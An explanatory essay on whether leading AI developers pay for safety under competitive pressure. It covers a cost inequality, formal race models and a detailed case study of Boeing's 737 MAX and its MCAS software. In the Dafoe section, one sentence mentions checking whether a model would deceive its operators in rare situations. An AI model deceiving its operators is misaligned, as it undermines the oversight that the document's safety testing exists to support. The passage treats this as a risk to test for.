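# When market leaders pay for safety under competition: industrial cases and what they say about AI developers

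## What safety costs a firm and when it has reason to pay

People who study AI governance, the rules and incentives under which companies build artificial intelligence, disagree about whether a developer that is ahead of its rivals will use some of its lead for safety. Some expect a company with a comfortable lead to test for longer and release later. Others expect it to cut that testing to keep its lead. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The worst accidents at issue have not happened, so both sides draw on industrial history, particularly the history of firms that dominated a market for aircraft, chemicals, cars or medicines and had to decide what a safer product was worth to them.

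A familiar argument holds that the transition to advanced AI is safer with one clear leader than with several close competitors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains the reasoning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Projects that run close together have an incentive to move fast and neglect safety. A project far in front can slow down around the point where AI overtakes people, when safety work is most valuable, and still arrive first. (Forethought, a research organisation, nonetheless guesses that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power.) The argument depends heavily on the leader choosing to slow down, which a lead makes possible but does not guarantee. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises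 a safety plan for a leading developer, assumes a responsible company, one to twelve months ahead, whose leadership will slow down for several months if necessary. It adds that the reality will probably be much less reasonable.

### Costs, leads and harms

A *safety cost* is the money, time, performance or sales a firm gives up to make harm from its product less likely or less severe. A bakery spends money when it tests its bread for traces of nuts, and a toy maker loses time when it misses Christmas to redo a choking test. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a speed limit on self-driving cars as an example of lost performance, and a company's refusal to build a facial recognition system that could harm civil liberties as an example of lost revenue.

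The *market leader* is the firm with the largest share, such as the supermarket where most of a town shops, or one of two firms that divide a market between them. Its lead is *secure* if the firm would keep it after paying a given safety cost, and *threatened* if the firm might lose it. A ferry company with the only licence on its route can cancel sailings in bad weather and keep its passengers, but if it had a rival nearby, it might lose them. Whether a lead is secure depends on the size of the cost, so a lead that would survive a week's delay might not survive a year's.

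*Slack* is profit or time that a firm can spend without losing its position. A firm can have plenty of one and none of the other. For example, a rich developer whose rival is two weeks behind has money for safety researchers but almost no time to let them work.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The driver could have paid more for a safer car, but a pedestrian in front of it had no say in the choice. The *share of harm borne* is the fraction of such damage that the firm itself bears through lawsuits, fines, lost sales or its own injury. A tenant who floods the flat below and pays for half the repairs bears a share of one half.

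In AI, the *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building a system that does what its developers intend, compared with building one without that assurance. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, while at the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the expense of development and the time before release. He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to restore it. For example, if the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice the computing power and the tax is 100%.

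The size of the safety tax may determine whether developers pay it, regardless of competition. *Safety tax functions* contrasts a tax that never exceeds 0.1%, which developers could pay fairly easily, with one of a thousand times the spending on capability, which would require very serious coordination. It may also be possible to shrink the tax. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, so that the average overhead stays small. This works only if developers can identify those tasks in advance.

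### One inequality

The terms fit together in a single inequality. It is a device of this reference, meant for sorting arguments, and it does not measure any real firm. A firm has reason to pay for a safety measure when

C + λV < Δp·h·D + S

The left side is what the firm gives up. C is the direct cost, including income lost during a delay. V is the value of the firm's position in the market, and λ (lambda) is how much paying for safety raises the chance of losing that position. The right side is what the firm gets. Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident, D is the total harm the accident would do to everyone, and h is the share of that harm the firm bears. S is any sales or strategic gain from being safer. If an accident would ruin the firm, h·D includes that loss.

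*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a fuller model along similar lines. It splits what it calls the racing hurdle into discounting (the preference for returns now over returns later), a hazard externality and a contest part. The hazard externality roughly corresponds to a low h, and the contest part to λV.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is considering a long round of tests that would cost it $1 billion. It estimates that the delay would add five percentage points to its chance of losing its $60 billion position to a rival. That is an expected loss of $3 billion, which brings the full cost of testing to $4 billion. The tests would lower the probability of a $100 billion accident by three percentage points. The firm would bear half the harm, so the tests would save it an expected 0.03 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1.5 billion. Customers would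 pay nothing extra, so S is zero. The firm does not run the tests because they would cost it $2.5 billion more than they would save.

If a rule instead requires every rival to run the same tests, λ falls to 0. The cost drops to $1 billion while the benefit stays at $1.5 billion, so the firm pays. If λ stays at 0 but the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, the benefit falls to $0.3 billion and the firm does not pay, even though nobody threatens its lead. The table also includes a case in which the firm bears all the harm but its rivals are free to skip the tests.

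| Invented case | λ | h | Cost to the firm | Benefit to the firm | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals may skip the tests | 5% | 0.5 | $4bn | $1.5bn | No |
| A rule binds the rivals | 0 | 0.5 | $1bn | $1.5bn | Yes |
| Nobody threatens the lead, little harm comes back | 0 | 0.1 | $1bn | $0.3bn | No |
| Rivals may skip the tests, all harm comes back | 5% | 1 | $4bn | $3bn | No |

For society as a whole, the tests are worth running in every row. They cost $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm, and what the leader loses by being overtaken mostly goes to the new leader (unless the new leader is more careless, in which case everyone loses something). But the firm runs the tests in only one of the four rows. If half the harm comes back to the firm, it pays for them only when λ is below about 0.8%, and even if λ is zero, it pays only when h is above one third.

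S is zero throughout the table, but in real markets it often is not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that can charge the firms using its system higher access fees when the system is safer. Competition among those customer firms generally raises spending on safety in the model. Leike gives an early example from OpenAI, where most customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses whether this could hold more widely, so that alignment work pays for itself. However, customers reward only the safety they can see. They can quickly tell whether a model follows instructions, but Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly evaluate even the safety of aviation software.

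### What would make the firm pay

In the base case, the firm refuses to pay for safety because it stands to lose $3 billion to its rivals. On the *secure-lead view*, a leader pays for safety when its lead is long enough to bring λ close to zero, and competition reduces what it pays. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about long-running technology races, in which a larger gap between first and second place gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. The value of the leader's position, V, also matters because it multiplies λ. If the position in the example were worth $600 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it would be enough to stop the firm from paying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the worry that the hope of a decisive advantage in AI could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. But V might be modest,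 since later entrants have done better than the pioneer in many markets. Boeing's 737 MAX, developed under pressure from Airbus, is the industrial test of the secure-lead view.

A rule that binds competitors lowers λ even for a firm with no lead, because the rival at the next pier has to cancel its sailings too. This is the core of the *binding-rules view*, that leaders pay for safety when their rivals must. Leike thinks that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. He suggests that even a 10% loss of performance might be too much, since customers who rent a model over the internet can switch easily. He notes that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he warns that the products differed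 in other ways.

Rules can also raise S. A leader that already has the safer product, or can make it more cheaply, gains when the law requires it of everyone. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and DuPont's role in the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, is the case to examine. The strategy works only if the rule covers every serious rival. A national law leaves λ above zero for a firm with strong competitors abroad, and AI companies can generally relocate.

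The *accountability view* holds that firms pay for safety when they bear the cost of the harm they cause, and that market position matters less than this exposure, h. Leike's essay supports the claim about market position. It argues that even a developer without competitors has reasons to avoid a safety technique that weakens its model or delays release, because customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay loses revenue. A secure lead therefore removes λV but leaves C unchanged. Askell and colleagues support the claim about h. They argue that a company certain to be first will invest in safety only as far as regulators, liability law and markets reward it, at least if profit is its sole motive. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom on safety probably because regulation, liability and market pressure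 already make them bear more of the cost of a failure. The cases of American car makers and the Tylenol poisonings test this view.

There are reasons to expect a low h for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that many harms from AI fall on third parties, that victims may struggle to trace them to a particular design choice, and that the reach of existing liability law is uncertain. Very large accidents also lower h, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could lose at most $60 billion. For an accident that does $100 billion of damage, h cannot exceed 0.6. For one that does $10 trillion, it cannot exceed 0.006, and the firm has no more reason to prevent the second than the first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should induce considerable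 safety spending against many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect research relevant to catastrophic ones.

### What the inequality leaves out

A firm acts on the probabilities it believes. If the developer whose rivals are bound by the rule thinks the tests would cut the risk by one percentage point instead of three, it sees a benefit of $0.5 billion and skips them. Askell and colleagues expect such overconfidence to be a hazard in AI, because even the people who build neural networks find the networks' failures hard to predict. Timing adds to the problem, because a precaution's value becomes obvious only after an accident. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* notes that before a launch, the danger of being scooped by a faster rival is more salient, and so is the possibility that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

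The inequality also treats the firm as one decision-maker, but a company has many. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date bears the full effect of a delay and may have left by the time anything goes wrong. For that manager, h is close to zero, however heavily the courts penalise the company. The ai2040 roadmap makes a related guess that chief executives will push strongly to stay ahead of their competitors.

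Conscience can also affect how much a firm spends on safety. Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote, analyse companies as if only profit moved them. They do not believe this, but treat it as a worst case and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. They think other motives will rarely push against responsible development, which may be too hopeful. An executive who counts injuries to strangers as a loss of her own will act as if h were higher than the law makes it, and will pay for more safety. But an executive who is convinced that her rivals are reckless has a moral as well as a commercial reason to stay ahead, and that conviction makes V larger.

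## The view that a secure lead pays for safety and a race erodes it

On the secure-lead view, a developer has limited money, computing power and staff time, and puts each where the next unit earns most. Askell and colleagues reason that a company will stop adding to its safety work once another week of it would earn less than another week spent on the product. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and second more than third, then "speed is more valuable when racing against others", and each company can be expected to invest less in responsible development than it would without competitors.

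One developer's cuts then give the others a reason to cut too. Suppose one of three developers drops two months of testing. This improves its chances of finishing first at its rivals' expense, so they have a reason to drop two months as well. Once they do, the three are in the same order as before, but all of them release riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Every company would prefer that they all kept testing, but each does better by cutting, given what it expects the others to do. They think the cuts could continue until winning is barely worthwhile. In an extreme case, a company might release a system it considers worse than none because it expects a rival's to be even worse.

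Some collective action problems are good for the public. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the low prices. Cuts to safety are more like pollution, because much of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

A company with a long lead can keep testing for safety even if a rival cuts its own tests, since two months of testing does not change who finishes first. Askell and colleagues also cite Breitmoser and co-authors' finding that races without a finish line tend to end with the leader holding a monopoly. If AI follows that pattern, the dangerous period is early, before any company has an entrenched lead.

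The boldest version of the view is that one developer is better than many. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) imagine competition so fast that society has no time to adopt safeguards. In that scenario, they write, "monopolization through a responsible AGI developer is preferable to breakneck competition", because a monopoly gives society time to understand the technology and regulate it. They add that AI safety researchers expect a few developers to be easier to monitor than many.

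This view depends heavily on the leader being responsible. Vipra and Korinek observe that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published statements about putting safety first, and that anyone who believed those statements would want the two companies to stay ahead of less concerned rivals. But they think the profit motive could undermine such promises. They also describe a scenario in which a few dominant firms spend their monopoly profits on larger models and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A monopolist also has less reason to improve its product in general, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments keep the market open to challengers and regulate the leading developers like public utilities.

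Even sympathetic economists doubt that a leader would use its slack for safety. Formal models of AI races help show what would have to be true for it to do so.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

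A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds a rival winning. Everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ (delta). Armstrong and colleagues state the result without the algebra, which is short. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win and receive about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower receives s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

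s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more, without tempting the follower to race.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to race. Safety of 0.4 still leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and the follower receives 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader chose safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake with safety just under 0.4 and receive almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would race. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 1, and a larger lead can't raise safety further.

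Less enmity between teams can increase safety, just as a longer lead can. If enmity in the first example fell from 0.5 to 0.2, a leader with the same lead of 0.2 would choose total safety. If enmity rose to 1, that leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging.

They also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the calculated risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to about 42%.

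The teams in the model are safer when they know less. If neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk at maximum enmity falls from 67% to 50%. *Racing to the Precipice* treats this as an example of information that does harm. Ignorance can also make a race worse. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points to earlier research in which a developer that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability, and to cases in which a developer gives up after discovering that it is far behind. The effect of a lead on safety may depend more on how large the leader believes it is than on its true size.

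The model's assumptions favour the secure-lead view. Safety slows a team down but costs it no money, and a prize won late is worth as much as one won early, so the direct cost C in the inequality is zero. If there is a disaster, the winner loses the entire prize. A leader with no rival near it therefore has every reason to choose total safety. The model shows how a rival can push a leader into risks it would rather avoid, but not whether a real leader, which has salaries to pay and bears only part of the harm from a disaster, would choose safety once the rival had gone.

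### Giving one developer a longer lead

If a long lead is useful, a government or a supplier might try to create one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when one developer can buy computing power more cheaply than its competitors. In the model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a developer with three times the performance of its only rival wins three times out of four. Higher performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, and the stronger this effect, the higher the alignment tax.

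The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues computed the outcome for many combinations of values. Their results are therefore patterns in those computations, not mathematical proofs. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster as small as desired, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. But unless the alignment tax is low, a small subsidy reduces safety, which recovers only when the developer's cost advantage becomes very large. Even the result for large subsidies assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that wants more powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep putting its resources into performance.

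Subsidizing the less cautious of two developers can lead to more safety overall than subsidizing the more cautious one. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues computed, this was true of developers that were alike except that one thought a disaster would harm it twice as much. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for the added danger. The rival has less need to cut corners if it gets the subsidy instead, and the cautious developer won't reduce its own safety very far to catch up.

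Jensen and colleagues also defined caution differently, as the belief that safety is hard to achieve. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer was reliably better when the two held very different beliefs, but often reduced safety when the difference was small. Helping a slightly more careful company pull slightly further ahead may therefore not improve safety, because both the lead and the difference in caution may be too small.

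Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, focus on the number of competitors. Each firm in their model divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger part of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

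When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but they increase the danger when there are too many. This partly reconciles the two scenarios in Vipra and Korinek, since a rich firm with few rivals might move faster and still be safer.

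In the Chicago model, a firm can also lead by example. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader that became more careful than its lead allowed would let the follower overtake it. The models probably differ because extra speed in the Chicago model only improves a firm's odds, so a firm under less pressure has less reason to speed up, whereas in the older model a small cut in safety at the right moment wins the race outright.

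### Racing to launch

A race can also affect how long a firm tests a finished system before releasing it. *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models two firms that each have a system that might be unsafe. Each firm can launch immediately, or test privately for one period and then decide whether to launch. If a launched system proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that launches first with a safe system keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

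An example with invented numbers shows how this tempts the firms. Suppose a safe system would earn $10 billion a year if it had the market to itself, and an unsafe one would cost its maker $45 billion. Each firm's system has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, and a year of testing would reveal whether it is. A firm that launches now can expect to lose $1 billion in the first year, because an 80% chance of earning $10 billion is worth $8 billion and a 20% chance of losing $45 billion costs $9 billion. If the two firms could decide together, both would test.

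But suppose that launching first would give a firm 70% of the market in the second year instead of half. The larger share matters only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of 64%, so the extra 20% of a $10 billion market is worth $1.28 billion on average. That is more than the $1 billion the firm expects to lose by skipping the test, so it launches. If going first secured only 60% of the market, the gain would be $0.64 billion and the firm would wait.

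Launching early is more tempting when the firms' technology is similar. If the two systems were always both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both are safe would rise to 80%, and the gain from launching first would rise to $1.6 billion. Choi and colleagues think this is relevant to AI because many products derive from a few similar models. They also find cases in which each firm launches early only because it expects the other to.

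Competition can also make firms wait too long. When private tests are unreliable, both firms learn something about the risks from a launch, so each may hold back in the hope that the other will go first. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the firms in the model go from launching too soon to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither firm launches early, and competition makes no difference.

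Removing the rival solves the problem in the example above, but in Choi and colleagues' analysis even a monopolist, with no rival to threaten its lead, launches too early if it bears too little of the harm. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns in profit. The firm then receives half of the total benefit, and its decisions match the public interest only if it also bears half of the total harm. If it bears less, it will launch at levels of risk that society would reject.

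A lead is also not always necessary for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily in the background. When the more capable system gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms are exactly level, they both pause as long as their systems are no more than a certain distance ahead of the safety research, and they race beyond that distance.

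Both firms in that model have something to lose, even though neither has a lead it could give up for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which credits a model of this description to Fudenberg and Koh, adds that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. So although knowing about a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can make restraint easier when firms can keep watching and responding to each other.

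### The part of safety that does not help a firm win

A common objection to this view is that competition often improves safety. Parents pay more for a safer car seat, so manufacturers compete to sell one. Something similar happens among the customer firms in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The paper's example is travel agencies that use the same developer's chatbot, which might embarrass an agency by giving customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings.

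An agency that reduces such accidents lowers its costs and takes business from the others. Competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they decided together, because as a group they gain nothing by taking each other's customers. For example, if five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the formulas imply that each agency has about 1.5 times as much safety data behind its chatbot as the group would have chosen.

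More competition does not always help, however. Five agencies each earn less than two would, so each has less to gain from a better chatbot. In the same example, each agency also has about 17% less safety data than it would with a single competitor, unless the developer supplies enough to make up the difference. The developer may also invest too little, because it must bargain over its fees and keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and mainly covers competition between a developer's customers, so we cannot use it to predict how two rival developers would treat a danger that customers cannot see.

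Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, has suggested separating these cases by defining "safety", when the concern is competition, as what is left after a firm has done everything that helps it win. Training a model to follow instructions falls outside this definition because customers reward it. But a developer might also spend a month checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or would deceive its operators in rare situations. A race threatens those checks if customers do not reward them.

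This narrows the secure-lead view considerably, so it no longer implies that competition makes products worse in general. A firm's total safety budget also becomes weak evidence, because much of the money may go to features that sell. The dividing line can also move. If customers began asking about rare failures after a public accident, firms would compete on testing for them.

Dafoe also defines competitive pressure more precisely, as how much a firm's chance of winning improves when it invests a little more in winning. The pressure is greatest between close rivals, and low for a firm so far ahead or behind that extra investment hardly matters. Harm to outsiders can make the problem much worse, but he thinks the problem can arise without it. In a war of attrition, for example, each side uses up its own resources until one gives up, and they use up more when the prize is larger. A firm might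 similarly accept risks to itself to stay in a close race.

### What the view predicts for real firms

If this view is right, a real firm should spend more on safety as its lead grows larger and more secure, and less when a rival closes in. Given Dafoe's point, this applies to precautions that customers do not notice or reward. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that loses half of its lead also cuts its safety by half, unless its original lead was longer than full safety required.

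Market share alone is a poor measure of a firm's lead, because a firm that sells nine out of ten units is still threatened if a competitor is about to launch something better. The better measure is whether the firm's managers thought they could afford a particular precaution.

Comparing a leader with a weaker competitor can also mislead, because the leader may be richer or face stricter regulators. A better test follows one firm before and after a strong rival appears, while the law and the firm's liability stay the same. Supporters of the view often cite firms that were rushing, such as Ford with the Pinto, but those cases bear mainly on the claim that a threatened firm cuts safety. The claim that a firm with a secure lead spends its spare resources on safety needs evidence from firms without close rivals, or from comparisons like those researchers have made between airlines' profits and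 accident records.

Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that a small increase in a lead might do no good, or even some harm, until the lead becomes very large. A firm with a modest lead that spent nothing extra on safety would therefore not refute the view. It would be much harder to reconcile the view with a firm that had a secure lead but skipped a cheap precaution, or with a threatened firm that paid for an expensive one when no rule required it.

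## Boeing's 737 MAX and the competition from Airbus

The 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that Boeing developed quickly after Airbus, its only large rival, announced a more fuel-efficient competitor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On the secure-lead view, Boeing took its time while it felt safe from competition and cut corners once Airbus threatened it. The order of events supports much of this account, but some of Boeing's worst decisions had little to do with Airbus.

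Most of the evidence here comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It followed an 18-month investigation and draws on Boeing's internal emails and slides and on interviews with the managers in charge. Democratic staff wrote it, and it often reads as one-sided against Boeing, so the documents it quotes are better evidence than its judgements about motive.

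### The order that changed Boeing's mind

Before 2010, Boeing and Airbus each had roughly half of the market for large single-aisle jets, which airlines use mainly on short and medium routes. Boeing sold the 737, which American regulators first certified in 1967, and Airbus sold the A320. Boeing had been considering an all-new successor to the 737 since 2005, under the name Project Yellowstone, but had not committed to building one.

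In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo ("new engine option"), a version of the existing A320 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The following month, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, played down the threat, telling employees that Airbus would find fitting new engines to the A320 harder than it expected. He doubted that Boeing would do the same with the 737, because he saw no compelling business case for it. He preferred a new small aircraft that might appear towards the end of the decade.

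American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed Boeing's mind. According to the *New York Times*, its chief executive phoned Boeing's in the spring of 2011 to say that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. To keep the business, Boeing would have to offer something similar soon. On 20 July, American announced that it would buy 460 jets, 260 from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. The Airbus order included 130 A320neos, and half of the Boeing order was for re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the new model in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

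Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst at the Teal Group, estimated in 2011 that an all-new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. The longer wait for an all-new aircraft probably mattered more to Boeing than the $7 billion difference. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so $7 billion is the profit on roughly 470 to 580 aircraft. By March 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, Boeing had orders for more than 3,600. Some of the airlines that placed those orders would have waited for an all-new aircraft, but many could have gone to Airbus, as American Airlines was about to do in 2011.

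The danger of the 737 MAX came from the particular changes Boeing made to an old design and from what it had promised airlines about those changes. Putting new engines on the 737 was not reckless in itself, since Airbus had just done the same with the A320.

### Larger engines and a software correction

The 737 sits low to the ground, and its engines hang below the wings. The MAX's engines were too large to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose landing gear by about eight inches. The changes made the aircraft's nose more likely to rise in certain flight conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, losing much of their lift.

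Boeing countered this tendency with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When MCAS detected that the nose was too high, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

MCAS acted on readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but Boeing designed MCAS to use the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

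In March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's requirements on stalls, but did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the change, later told investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had trusted the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

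On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air jet in Indonesia with a refurbished sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

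Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash, and some commentators also blamed the pilots. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that manufacturers should not build in traps and expect pilots to overcome them. After the crashes, Boeing said it would connect MCAS to both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. These changes suggest that Boeing could have built a much safer MCAS without giving up the re-engined aircraft for the $10 billion alternative.

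### The promise about pilot training

Boeing had told airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training before flying the MAX. The FAA grades the training for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can consist of reading printed material, to Level E. Boeing aimed for Level B, which allowed computer lessons instead of simulator sessions. Teal called this a "design objective" of the programme, so engineers had to avoid features that might lead the FAA to require a higher level.

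The promise that pilots would not need simulator training was valuable because airlines had few suitable simulators. In 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that for some customers a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable". The promise also protected Boeing's position against Airbus. An airline whose pilots fly the 737 has a reason to buy another 737, but a weaker one if the new model requires expensive retraining.

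Boeing made the promise a financial obligation in December 2011, in its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. If the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would have to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million. The penalty would have been at least $200 million on Southwest's 200 firm orders, and nearly $400 million if Southwest also exercised its options on another 191 aircraft. A $1 million cut was about 7% to 8% of the profit Moody's estimated Boeing would make on each aircraft. The penalty on the Southwest contract alone could hardly have threatened Boeing's place in the market.

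MCAS put the promise of no simulator training at risk. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function. In July 2014, while the FAA was still questioning the plan, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots certified on the previous 737 would not need a simulator course.

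Within hours of the March 2016 redesign that made MCAS more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA provisionally approved Level B training that August and estimated that the lessons would take about two hours. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours. Its chief technical pilot later discouraged airlines that still wanted simulator sessions, and boasted to a colleague in December 2017 that he was saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

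Competition for customers therefore worked against pilot training as a precaution. An airline could easily see how much it would save on training, but could not easily tell whether MCAS would behave safely with a broken sensor. This resembles the problem Dafoe describes, in which a race threatens the part of safety that buyers do not reward. Here, buyers were paying for less training, and Boeing had a written contract that specified how much the reduction was worth.

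### Precautions that Boeing declined or weakened

The House report describes many warnings that did not lead to a safer aircraft. Several came from authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check on its behalf that designs meet its rules.

| Year | Precaution | Who raised it | What Boeing did | Reason or cost on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Retesting of the aircraft's electronics | Part of Boeing's own programme | Cut 2,000 working hours, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work | To lower costs |
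| 2012 | A display to tell pilots that MCAS had failed to activate | Boeing's early design work | Added the warning to an existing alert for Speed Trim | None stated |
| From 2012 | A modern crew alerting system | A current FAA rule | Asked for an exception, which the FAA granted | Cost, delay and extra pilot training |
| 2013 | Synthetic airspeed, a computed check on the measured speed | A Boeing engineer | Rejected it | Cost, and the risk of a simulator requirement |
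| 2015 | Protection against the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor | An authorized representative | Kept MCAS dependent on one sensor | None stated |
| 2016 | A response to repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings | An authorized representative and another engineer, after a test flight | Made no adequate change | Colleagues discounted the danger |
| 2017 | More simulator training | Some foreign airlines | Opposed it, and talked at least one airline out of it | The no-simulator goal |
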